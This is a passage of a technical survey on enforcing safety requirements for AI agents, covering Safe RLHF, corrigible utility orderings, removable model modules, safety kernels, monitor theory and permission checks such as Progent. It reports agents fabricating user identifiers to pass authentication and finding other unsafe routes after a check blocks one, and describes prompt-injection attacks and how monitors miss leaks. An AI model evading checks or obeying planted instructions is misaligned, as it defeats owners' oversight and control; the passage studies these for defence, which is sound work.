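If the trouble comes from training one model to meet many requirements at once, a developer might start by separating the requirements. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to get high scores from the reward model. A single score covers both helpfulness and harm, so when a rater prefers a useful but risky answer to a safe but useless one, nobody can later separate the rater's judgment of helpfulness from their judgment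 of harm.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked raters about helpfulness and harm separately and trained a model on each set of judgements. The reward model gives an answer a helpfulness score R. The cost model gives it a harm score C, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Training then looks for the weights θ that solve

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ 0

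where E means the average over prompts and answers. In practice the algorithm maximises E[R] − λE[C], and raises the multiplier λ for as long as the average cost is above the limit. Suppose one answer has R = 5 and C = 2, and a safer one has R = 3 and C = −1. With λ at 0.5 the harmful answer wins by 4 to 3.5. With λ at 1 the safer answer wins by 4 to 3. Over three rounds of training on a small model, the share of harmful answers to test prompts fell from about 53% to 2.5%.

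The limit applies to an average, so overcautious answers can offset a harmful one. Nine overcautious answers scoring −1 and one very harmful answer scoring +8 average −0.1, which satisfies the constraint. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) identified this problem in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and penalised violations on each prompt instead.

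Scoring harm and helpfulness separately lets an engineer test the cost model alone. It also lets a developer replace the cost model when the definition of harm changes, without collecting new judgements about helpfulness. But neither scorer is part of the finished language model, which has one set of weights trained on both scores, so the separation exists only in the training signal. Thorough testing of the cost model can show what the developer asked for, but the language model may have learned something different.

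Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) deal with part of that gap in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train against a pessimistic version of the cost limit, then test the finished model on fresh prompts. The model passes only if a statistical upper bound on its average cost is below the real limit. This doesn't separate anything inside the weights either. The guarantee covers only prompts that resemble the test prompts, and an attacker has a reason to write an email that doesn't resemble them. It also relies on the cost model to measure harm, which makes the cost model part of the trusted base.

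### Utility terms in a strict order

Under a multiplier like λ, enough helpfulness can still outweigh some harm. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a scheme in which no amount of task reward can outweigh disobedience. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. The agent has five utility terms, in order of priority: deference to people, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that a gain on a lower term never outweighs a loss on a higher one.

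In a simplified version with two terms, deference has a weight of 10 and is worth 1 if the agent obeys an order to stop and 0 if it carries on. The task reward has a weight of 1 and lies between 0 and 1. By carrying on, the agent would gain at most 1 and lose 10, so it stops. The scheme works only if the task reward has a maximum, because an unlimited reward could eventually outweigh any fixed penalty. This resembles what Suh calls a decoupled design, with deference settled before the task reward.

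Nayebi proves that an agent of this kind behaves corrigibly in a simple game where a person may switch it off. A further theorem extends the result to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. It shows that if each term is learned with a small average error and the agent plans almost optimally, the chance of a safety violation stays below a calculable bound.

Large weights also magnify errors. Suppose two draft replies are equally deferential, but the learned deference term wrongly scores the worse one 0.15 higher. A weight of 10 turns that error into 1.5, which is more than the entire range of the task reward, so the agent will send the worse draft. The theorem limits only the average error, so an attacker can search for the rare email on which the error is large.

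The agent's design determines whether the five terms stay separate. An engineer can inspect the deference term in the running system if the program keeps the terms as separate functions and consults them each time it chooses an action. If a developer only uses the combined score to train a language model, the finished product doesn't include the terms, just as it doesn't include the reward and cost models. The email assistant's model picks its next step by generating text and does not calculate a ranked utility, so the proof does not apply to it unless the designer adds a planner that calculates one.

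Nayebi also shows that once an adversary can modify an agent, no general procedure can decide whether the modified version will ever violate corrigibility, though it is possible to check whether it will do so within a fixed number of steps.

### Weights that someone can remove

Another group of methods controls which parts of the model learn from which data. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) blocked parts of the gradient during training so that chosen text would mainly affect chosen weights. They listed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "influenza" and "vaccine". In a model with 0.7 billion weights, they directed learning from those tokens into a small set of units in the first eight layers. They then deleted those units.

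To test whether the knowledge was gone, they retrained the model on virology text. Afterward, its loss on hazardous biology was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, while its loss on general web text was 0.032 higher. The deletion affected much more than the 20 listed tokens.

The original method was inefficient. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model trained with it finished at roughly the loss that a second model, trained on data from which a weak filter had removed much of the biology, had reached after 20% of its training. The paper's own variant blocks different parts of the gradient and gives a better trade-off between removing some knowledge and keeping the rest.

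Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built removable parts into the model from the start. Their main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each layer had a large shared core and one module per subject, each a tenth of the core's width.

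When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module both process it. Training always updates the module on this text, but updates the core only half the time. When the text is general, training updates the core, and in a fifth of cases a randomly chosen module runs alongside it so that the core learns to work with or without modules. After training, the developer switches off any modules a given user should not have.

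Roland and colleagues compared the modular model with data filtering, which means training a separate model from scratch for each combination of subjects and leaving out the unwanted text. The modular model came close to five filtered models with about a fifth of the training compute. They also tried to restore removed subjects by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens, which was about as hard with the modular model as with the filtered ones. The pattern held for models with 50 million to 5 billion weights.

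Modules removed subjects more effectively than filtering when half the training text had no subject label. On the removed subjects, the modular model was as capable as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, while the filtered model matched one that had completed 85%. Filtering treats unlabelled virology as ordinary text, so every part of the model can learn it. In the modular model, learning from such text seems to shift towards the module that already specialises in virology.

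Those percentages also show how incomplete removal is. In a smaller experiment on children's stories, the team left out one topic, stories about a deadline. The filtered model still predicted deadline stories as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training, and the modular model predicted them as well as an ordinary model did after 61%. Predicting a story about a deadline mostly takes general knowledge of English and of stories.

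Removable modules are the clearest case here of a separation that remains in the trained weights. An engineer can delete a module and measure what the model loses. Erasing knowledge after ordinary training is less reliable. Roland and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly reversed the erasure method they tested. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that most of the erasure methods they examined appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

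Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would last through the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a raw model into an assistant, or whether it would hold in the largest models. They also expect that no method will cleanly separate two abilities that overlap heavily.

The approach also suits only some requirements. It could help with the ban on answering dangerous requests, because giving instructions for a poison takes specific knowledge. It could not enforce approval for deletions, because the assistant needs to be able to delete emails and the requirement concerns when it does so. A module for deleting, if anyone could build one, would have to stay switched on.

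### Leaving material out of the training data

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied the simplest method to a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights and nobody can recall them afterwards. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without these cuts.

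When Moonshot removed the material, the model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but it still solves 81% of the tasks. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The uncut version had gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and the cut version kept about five-sixths of that gain.

One reason may be that the model was built on an earlier one. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) concludes that K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking. The other likely reason is that someone who can find and fix an obscure bug has most of the skills needed to exploit one, and Moonshot wanted a strong programmer. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

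This result measures something different from the experiments with filtered text, although it looks worse beside them. Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text on a subject, which depends heavily on specialist facts, while Moonshot measured whether a model can carry out an attack. A model can partly work out how to do that from general programming skill.

Filtering changes the finished weights, so its effect remains after training, unlike a separate reward model, which is gone by then. But it leaves no component to inspect, and an engineer can't tell from a list of deleted documents what the model is unable to do. If the email assistant ran on a filtered model, the learned monitor might have fewer dangerous answers to catch, but the design matrix would still need an X in the model's column for that requirement.

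## Which safety requirements a separate component can enforce

Training puts every requirement into the same weights, so a designer who wants a separate component to enforce a requirement has to put that component outside the model. This works for only some requirements. A small program can block unapproved payments, but nobody knows how to write one that ensures the assistant gives good advice. Computer scientists worked out much of the theory behind this difference before language models existed, while designing secure computers and machines whose failures could hurt people.

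### Kernels and faults of commission

Secure computers often have a security kernel, a small and fairly simple component that guarantees the security of the whole system. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether a kernel could also guarantee other properties, particularly safety. He concluded that a kernel can rigorously guarantee that certain faults of commission will not occur. A system commits a fault of commission when it does something it should not do, such as paying a forged bill, and a fault of omission when it fails to do something it should, such as paying a real one.

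Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, sets out two conditions for a kernel of Rushby's kind. Let P be the safety predicate, a statement about the system's variables that must always be true. The kernel must control every variable that P mentions, and P must hold after any sequence of operations, inside the kernel or outside it:

for every α in op\*, P(α)

where op\* is the set of all sequences of operations. The rest of the software may be faulty or even hostile, and designers of security kernels assume that an enemy wrote it. This suits an AI agent, because the engineer does not have to predict what the model will request.

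For the rule that no payment goes out without the owner's confirmation, the variables in P are payments and confirmations, so the permission check must control both the bank password and the record of what the owner has confirmed. If the model can write to that record, the guarantee fails, however carefully an engineer has examined the check. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure in practice, in which models got past authentication checks by making up user identifiers. A check that takes the user's identity from the model does not control one of the variables in its rule.

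### A kernel for traffic lights

Ammann applied the idea to traffic lights. A controller responds to road sensors, network messages and emergency vehicles that demand right of way, and its source code can exceed 10 megabytes. The kernel, a small part of that software, stores the colour of each light and the time it last changed. The rest of the software can affect the lights only through the kernel's seven operations.

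The predicate P has four parts. In normal operation, at least one of any two directions whose traffic could collide has a red light. A light leaves red only after every conflicting light has been red for a set clearance period. A light leaves yellow only after a set time. After an error, the lights flash for a minimum period before normal operation resumes.

The software could call these operations in infinitely many orders, but an engineer can cover them all by induction. It is enough to show that P is true at the start and that no single operation can make it false. The operation that turns a light red, for example, refuses to do so unless the light is yellow and

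current time − time of last change ≥ required yellow period

Software outside the kernel cannot write to the stored colours and times, so it cannot make P false either. Ammann sketched these proofs informally. Working through the formal versions exposed a missing assumption, that no direction conflicts with itself. If one did, its light would have to stay red for ever.

Builders of AI agents now use the same argument. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine whose users can state what their rules must never allow. A language model tries to prove, by induction over the agent's run, that the rules never allow it, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects the proof. The policy in the paper's experiments has 24 rules and many lists of permitted items and exemptions, so a person could easily overlook a gap.

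Ammann also considered a faulty traffic-light program from earlier research. It turned the north–south light from green straight to red, with no yellow, and then gave east–west traffic a green. The kernel would block both steps, preventing a fault of commission. But unless the rest of the software recovered, the north–south light would stay green and east–west drivers would keep waiting, which is a fault of omission.

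The kernel does not enforce the minimum time that traffic engineers set for a green light, because an ambulance may need to cut the light short, and doing so is not dangerous. A kernel applies its rules without exception, so a rule that sometimes needs exceptions belongs elsewhere in the software.

### What a component can observe and control

Traffic lights already had a separate safety device, mounted outside the controller, which forces the lights into a safe flashing state when it detects a fault. Ammann compares it with the kernel, which runs inside the controller, at a junction where the traffic engineer has specified 4 seconds of yellow and 2 seconds of clearance. Six seconds must then pass between the end of one green and the start of a conflicting one. The external device enforces the same 2.6-second minimum at every junction, kept short because drivers would not tolerate long delays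 everywhere, so it would accept a gap of only 5 seconds. The kernel would reject that gap because it has the junction's own settings.

The kernel can also miss faults, because it controls the commands sent to the lamps and not the lamps themselves. If a short circuit lights two conflicting greens, the kernel's records still show one of them as red. The external device checks the actual signals and detects the fault, so Ammann recommends keeping both the kernel and the device.

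A separate component can enforce a requirement only on what it can observe and control. Suppose the owner of the email assistant confirms a payment of $40, but the model requests one of $400. The bank allows it because the amount is within the daily limit of $1,000 and the bank has no record of what the owner confirmed. The permission check has that record, so it blocks the payment. But if a thief uses the owner's card in a shop, only the bank can block the payment, because the purchase doesn't go through the permission check.

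*A Safety Kernel Architecture* (Wika and Knight, 1994) describes a kernel designed to enforce safety policies even when the software around it is unreliable, so that engineers could verify the kernel instead of a large amount of application software. In *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies* (1995), Wika studied the approach on an experimental neurosurgical device and a university's research reactor, and concluded that a kernel could enforce a significant set of policies, those directly related to the device's operation. For the email assistant, the corresponding operations are tool calls such as paying, deleting and sending, and they don't include giving sound advice.

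### Safety properties and liveness properties

Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs, makes this distinction more exactly. A run is the sequence of states a system passes through, and a property is a set of acceptable runs. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) distinguish two kinds of property. The first, a safety property, forbids something bad. If a run violates it, the violation happens at a definite point, and nothing later in the run can repair it. "No payment before approval" is a safety property because an unapproved payment violates it immediately and permanently.

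A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually. No unfinished run can violate it, because the good thing may still happen. "Every approved bill eventually gets paid" is a liveness property. However long the assistant has delayed, it could still pay the bill tomorrow.

Whether a requirement is a "safety" property in this sense does not depend on whether breaking it is dangerous. "The assistant never uses an exclamation mark" is a safety property, while some requirements that matter a great deal for people's safety are not.

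Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. "The assistant pays each bill after the owner approves it, and not before" combines the two examples above. A designer can often split a requirement this way and give a separate component the part that forbids something, but the rest still depends on whatever performs the task.

### What a monitor of one run can enforce

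Schneider (2000) showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program's steps and stopping the program just before a forbidden one. Such a monitor evaluates each run by itself. It has no information about future steps, so it must stop a forbidden sequence even if later steps would have put it right. It also has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Rushby had already reached a similar conclusion for kernels by a less formal argument.

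Schneider's example is a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and then stops the program at any attempt to send. Defining "send" is difficult because the designer has to find every way the program can send data. There may be many, including image links, and some may be hard to find.

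A monitor often needs a record of more than one earlier event. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to an assistant that sends email and moves money. One of the assistant's policies caps the total any recipient can receive in a day. The gate (Ray's term for a component that decides on each action before it happens) can enforce this cap exactly if it keeps a running total for each recipient and has a trusted clock. It can also enforce a rule that the assistant sends nothing after the user revokes its access.

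Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, measured how much it helps a guard to remember earlier steps. They gave an agent a calendar task in which it could disclose too much through a series of individually permitted steps. The agent disclosed too much in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each step with the purpose of the task, it still did so in 20 of another 60 runs. With a guard that added up the disclosures so far, it never did, and that guard blocked none of the harmless runs.

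Schneider's analysis also shows that several monitors of this kind can watch the same program and together enforce all their policies, because stopping additional runs never breaks a safety property. A designer can therefore write one small policy for each requirement and enforce it in its own component.

However, a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for a reply" is a safety property, because a late reply breaks it at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot keep time from passing, even by stopping the program. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore separates the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can forbid logins for three time units after a failure, because it can observe the failure and the clock and prevent the login. It cannot guarantee delivery within three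 time units of a request. After three ticks of the clock, the delivery may still arrive in time, but the monitor cannot prevent the fourth tick, which would make it late.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, replied to Schneider that a monitor that can hold actions back and insert others can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A gate has to allow or block the payment before it is clear whether the confirmation will come, so it cannot enforce this rule. A monitor can enforce it by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. For the email assistant, this works only if the model can write the confirmation before the payment has gone through. If the confirmation has to quote the bank's receipt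 number, the model cannot write it in time, and the monitor will never release the payment.

### Requirements that compare several runs

Some requirements apply to the whole set of runs a system could produce. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named these requirements hyperproperties in their paper *Hyperproperties*. A limit on the average response time over all runs is a hyperproperty, because a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast. Noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs do not affect what outsiders observe, is also a hyperproperty, as was every other information flow policy they examined.

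Pandey and colleagues give an example close to the email assistant. An owner lets a scheduling assistant tell people when the owner is free, but not why the owner is busy. In one run, a busy period is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same period is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both runs, so each offer is acceptable. But if the reason for the busy period determines which slot the assistant offers, a colleague who has noticed the pattern can infer that the owner has an interview.

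The rule the assistant has broken covers any two runs, t and t′:

if request(t) = request(t′) and permitted(t) = permitted(t′), then disclosed(t) = disclosed(t′)

where "permitted" is the information the purpose allows the assistant to use, in this case which slots are free. A single run can never break this rule, because it always matches itself. Any alarm about a single run is therefore a false alarm, and a monitor that never raises false alarms will detect none of these leaks. This is a theorem, and it holds however intelligent the monitor is.

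Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models, and the results matched the theorem's prediction. When the models saw the leaking runs one step at a time, eight never objected in 30 trials each. The ninth objected in three trials, but it also objected in one of 30 trials with a harmless version. When the models saw both runs together, which gave them the comparison they had lacked, eight caught the leak every time and one caught it in 17 of 30 trials.

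A monitor can get around this limit by comparing runs. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) includes a setting in which the enforcement mechanism observes several runs at the same time. Comparing runs takes a lot of memory and computation because, as *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021) explains, the monitor has to store the runs it has seen and keep checking the growing collection. A thousand runs make 499,500 pairs. Ordinary use of an email assistant will also rarely produce two runs that differ only in a secret, so a tester would have to create them by changing the secret and running the task again. Pandey and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found no leak in 80 trials, which puts the leak rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence.

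The rule that blocking more never does harm also fails for hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that randomly outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Removing the first two options leaves only runs that the old system could have produced, but the new system always reveals the secret. A permission check could have the same effect. Suppose the assistant picks slot 10 or slot 11 by tossing a coin, and a check refuses slot 10 whenever it follows an interview, to allow for travel. A colleague who is offered slot 10 can then infer that there was no interview.

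### Sorting the assistant's requirements

The table sorts the email assistant's five safety requirements and three other things an owner would want from it. "Fully" assumes the component controls every route to the action.

| Requirement | Can it move out of the model? | What a component can enforce | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments and deletions need approval | Fully | No payment or deletion without a matching confirmation | Careless approval by the owner |
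| The owner can stop it | Fully | No tool call after the stop order arrives | Actions already taken |
| Private mail stays private | Partly | No private text in messages to outsiders | Hints in what the assistant chooses to do |
| Strangers' text causes no actions | Partly | No action of a kind the owner's request does not allow | Influence over choices among allowed actions |
| No help with dangerous requests | Partly | No answer that a monitor has rejected | Dangerous answers the monitor misses |
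| Honesty | Partly | Reports of the assistant's actions match the log | Nearly everything else it tells people |
| Timely action | Partly | Routine jobs that a simple program can do by itself | Jobs that need the model |
| Good advice | Not at all | Nothing | All of it |

A separate component can fully enforce the approval and stopping requirements because they forbid specific events that it can observe and prevent. The stop order still has to reach the switch, and the switch can't recall emails the system has already sent.

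A separate component can enforce part of the ban on leaks. Sending a private letter to an outsider is a single event, and the component can use labels attached to the data to block it. The choice of meeting slot, however, leaks information without copying any private text, so a monitor that sees only one run cannot catch the leak without also blocking harmless offers.

The requirement about strangers' text has the same structure, although it looks like a simple ban. An email caused a payment if the assistant would have acted differently had the email been different, so establishing the cause means comparing two runs. A component can restrict the kinds of action available for a given request. For example, it can block every payment when the owner asks for a list of restaurants. But it cannot detect whether a restaurant is at the top of the list because of its food or because its website contained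 hidden instructions to the model.

The difficulty in blocking dangerous help is recognising it. Ray's theory covers conditions that depend on meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data. The gate's guarantee is exact relative to the test it uses, but the only test available for such conditions is a fallible judge.

The model itself has to meet most of the honesty requirement. A permission check has no access to what the model believes, and most statements in an email can't be checked against a record. Claims about the assistant's own actions are an exception, because a program can compare "I paid the bill on Tuesday" with the bank's log, or write such reports from the log without using the model.

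No monitor can make the model act on time, but another component can sometimes act in its place. For example, a standing order at the bank will pay the rent on the first of the month even if the assistant has crashed. The owner has to approve the order in advance, or the payment would violate the approval requirement. The model is still needed to read an unexpected letter from a court and answer it by the deadline.

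A separate component cannot enforce even part of the requirement to give good advice, because the requirement is entirely about doing something well. A component that recognised bad advice could block it, but the owner would then have no advice.

### Replacing a requirement with a stricter one

Schneider points out that when a requirement is unenforceable, a designer can still secure it through any enforceable policy that implies it, and that mechanisms said to prevent information flow work this way. For example, "Send nothing to outsiders after reading private mail" is a safety property that a two-state monitor can enforce. If the monitor controls every way of sending, nothing goes to outsiders after the system reads private mail, so the mail cannot influence what they are sent.

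The stricter policy also forbids harmless runs. For example, an assistant under this policy could not reply to a friend after reading the friend's email. In the extreme case, which Schneider mentions, the policy forbids everything, which makes the system perfectly secure but useless.

A designer can often reduce the drawbacks of enforcing a requirement by restricting what the model sees instead of what it does. Pandey and colleagues suggest producing each disclosure from the permitted information alone. A small program would reduce the calendar to free and busy slots, and the model would choose a slot without receiving the reasons for the busy ones. The reasons then cannot affect the choice, and an engineer can check this by examining the program. However, the assistant also can't use the reasons helpfully, such as by leaving time to travel back from a hospital appointment.

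Replacing a requirement with a stricter safety property works for bans but not for duties. A designer can replace "the bill eventually gets paid" with "the bill gets paid within five steps", which is stricter and is a safety property. But if a monitor stops the assistant at the fifth step, the bill is still unpaid.

Ray measured how much a strict gate can reduce task completion when its test is fallible. With no gate, attacks on an agent succeeded in 4.7% of 949 test episodes. A gate that used a small language model as its judge reduced this to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate with a larger judge blocked only 12% of calls and left task completion almost unchanged at 24.3%, but attacks succeeded in 3.2% of episodes, which was not a statistically significant improvement on having no gate.

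Refusals also changed what the agent did next. In a paired comparison of 389 cases, the stricter gate stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five attacks succeeded only when the gate was on. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* similarly describes models that found another unsafe route after a check blocked the direct one. A designer therefore cannot determine the effect of a stricter policy by counting the actions in old logs that it would have blocked, and has to run the agent again with the policy in place.

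The inconvenience of the stricter policy also depends on how often it interrupts ordinary work. An owner who pays ten bills a month may hardly notice having to confirm each one, but the same rule for outgoing email could mean fifty confirmations a day.

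## Permission checks on tool calls

A permission check on tool calls is an agent's version of a reference monitor, a small component that checks every action against a policy before it happens. Before the scaffold runs a call the model has requested, a fixed program examines the tool's name, the call's arguments and any context the program itself keeps, such as a record of what the owner has confirmed. The program then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person.

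The idea comes from military computing. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) advised the United States Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The main concern was a malicious user who wrote programs to take over the operating system. Designers of existing systems had not expected an attack from inside, so their controls guarded against accidents. Every known team that had tried to break into such a system had succeeded, and even a failed attempt would not have shown that the system was secure. A model that has read a stranger's email is in much the same position as Anderson's malicious user, since it is already inside the system and may be following someone else's instructions.

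Anderson required a reference monitor to check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies these requirements to agents. The email assistant's check meets them only if the model has no other route to the bank, the model cannot write to the record of confirmations, and the rules are simple enough for an engineer to work out what they allow.

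The demands do not determine which actions the rules should allow. To decide this, security engineers have relied since the 1970s on the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the permissions its job requires. An assistant summarising the morning's mail needs permission to read mail, but not to send or delete it, or to make payments. If it has no permission to send mail, a planted instruction to forward the inbox fails even when the model tries to follow it.

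### A policy for payments and deletions

A short policy for the email assistant might have eight rules. The check applies the first one that matches.

1. Block a payment of more than $500.
2. Allow a payment if its account number and amount match a confirmation from the owner that the check has not used before.
3. Send any other payment to the owner's phone.
4. Block a deletion of more than 20 messages.
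5. Allow a deletion if the owner has confirmed that exact list of messages.
6. Send any other deletion to the owner's phone.
7. Allow searching and reading mail.
8. Block everything else.

Suppose the model requests a payment of $84.20 to account 4471. Rule 1 does not match. Rule 2 does not match either, because the owner has not confirmed anything. Rule 3 sends the call to the phone, which shows the account number and amount from the call itself, not from the model's description. When the owner confirms, the check records the confirmation. Rule 2 then allows the payment and marks the confirmation as used. If the model repeats the call, rule 3 sends it to the phone again.

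Suppose a stranger sends an email claiming that the owner wants old mail cleared out. The model requests the deletion of 212 messages and adds a field saying that the owner has approved. Rule 4 blocks the call. The extra field has no effect because no rule uses it. The model might then split the job into batches of 20, but rule 6 would send each batch to the phone, and the owner would see 11 requests to delete mail.

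An engineer can verify all this by reading the eight rules and the program that applies them, without knowing anything about the model. Unlike data labels, the rules do not track where an account number came from, so they do not protect an owner who confirms a forged bill.

### Progent's rules and who writes them

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-studied permission check for agents, which sits between an agent and its tools. Each Progent rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet set conditions. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern, and they can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". Each rule also sets what Progent does after blocking a call: end the run, ask the user, or return an error message so that the model can try something else. Progent checks rules that forbid before rules that allow,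 and blocks any call that no rule covers.

A single fixed policy for all tasks would have to be loose. Sending email, for example, is necessary when the user says "email Alice an update" but dangerous when the user asks for a summary of unread mail. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each task and update it as the agent works.

In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The first policy, written from the request alone, allows only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy-writing model proposes adding the tools for reading mail, looking up the user's Slack name and posting. Once the agent has found the name, the model narrows the posting rule to that recipient. One of the recent emails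 contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, and the policy-writing model might follow this instruction and propose a rule that allows the forwarding.

Progent guards against such a mistake with a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. The solver checks whether a proposed policy P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

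Progent adopts a new policy automatically if it allows nothing that the old one did not. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. For example, Progent can narrow the Slack recipient automatically, but it needs approval to add permission to send email. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, even if the policy-writing model is fooled. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates were expansions.

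### Results on AgentDojo

Shi and colleagues ran most of their tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated tools for banking, travel, office work and Slack, and some of the data they read contains planted instructions. It has 97 user tasks and 629 task-attack pairs. When GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote the policies, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. With a policy written from the user's request and never updated, 2.5% of attacks succeeded.

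In the 1.0% run, the approver accepted every expansion, to imitate a careless user. Progent's guarantee therefore offered no protection, and the result mostly measures how rarely the attacks led GPT-4o to write a harmful policy. The rate was somewhat lower when the approver rejected every expansion. It was 0% when a person reviewed every policy, but this assumes a reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would always reject a malicious address.

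Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks that steer the agent towards a particular hotel, because Progent does not cover attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. Progent also does not cover attacks that manipulate what the agent tells the user.

### Attacks written with Progent in mind

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed texts, so a defence can do well against them and still fail against an attacker who studies the defence. Narisetty and colleagues point to twelve earlier defences, many of which had seemed nearly perfect on fixed tests. Other researchers adapted their attacks to these defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

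In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent again, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both agent and policy writer. They took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the study three times. On average, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The team then wrote an attack that targeted the policy writer by disguising the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step. It succeeded 2.6% of the time.

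The averages include the office setting, where no attack worked even without a defence because the small model did not follow planted instructions while reading and summarising. In the other two settings, attacks succeeded on average about 39% of the time without Progent, 6% with it and 4% under the adapted attack. The adapted attack succeeded slightly more often than the standard one in banking and less often on Slack.

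Narisetty and colleagues do not think this proves that Progent can withstand a determined attacker. They tested one defence on one weak model with one handwritten attack template. Disguising the action may also have made the instruction less persuasive to the agent, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack. They did not try an attack optimised with access to the model's weights, or one that reaches its goal using only permitted tools. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds security products on this kind of defence.

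A larger study, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports the result. It used a language model to rewrite attacks repeatedly, knowing only whether each version had worked, and tried them on ten defences and five models. Fixed tests had overstated the strength of many of the defences, but Progent remained largely effective. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by up to 7 percentage points. Attacks generally succeeded most often when a request left the choice of action to outside text, as "do everything on my to-do list" does. With Progent, the attack success rate was at most 11% for every kind of request.

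### When a model writes the policy

If a model writes the payment rules and nobody reviews them, the model's entry for approval in the design matrix changes from zero to X. Having a second model write the rules does not restore the zero, because the second model reads some of the same untrusted text. Progent limits this exposure by asking the model that writes the policy whether an update is needed before showing it what the tool returned.

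The designer can keep the zero result by writing the payment and deletion rules by hand. Progent applies handwritten rules first, and the model-written policy cannot allow anything they forbid. But the model-written policy decides any call that the handwritten rules do not mention. The designer therefore has to forbid unconfirmed payments explicitly, because a rule that only allows confirmed payments would leave unconfirmed ones to the model-written policy.

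Another option is to have the model write the policy before it reads anything from outside. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model turns the user's request into three kinds of limit: which values an argument may take, how large one action may be, and how much the actions may add up to over the whole task. For example, the limits might be "pay only this account", "at most $200 per transfer" and "at most three emails". A fixed program then enforces them. Planted text cannot change these limits, although the model may still misread the request.

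The third kind of limit matters because calls that are each permitted can together cause harm. A Progent rule checks only the arguments of one call, so a rule that allows an $84.20 payment to account 4471 also allows the model to make that payment twice.

### When a person gives the approval

Any policy that sends tool calls to a person for approval makes that person part of the trusted base. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked users to approve every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests.

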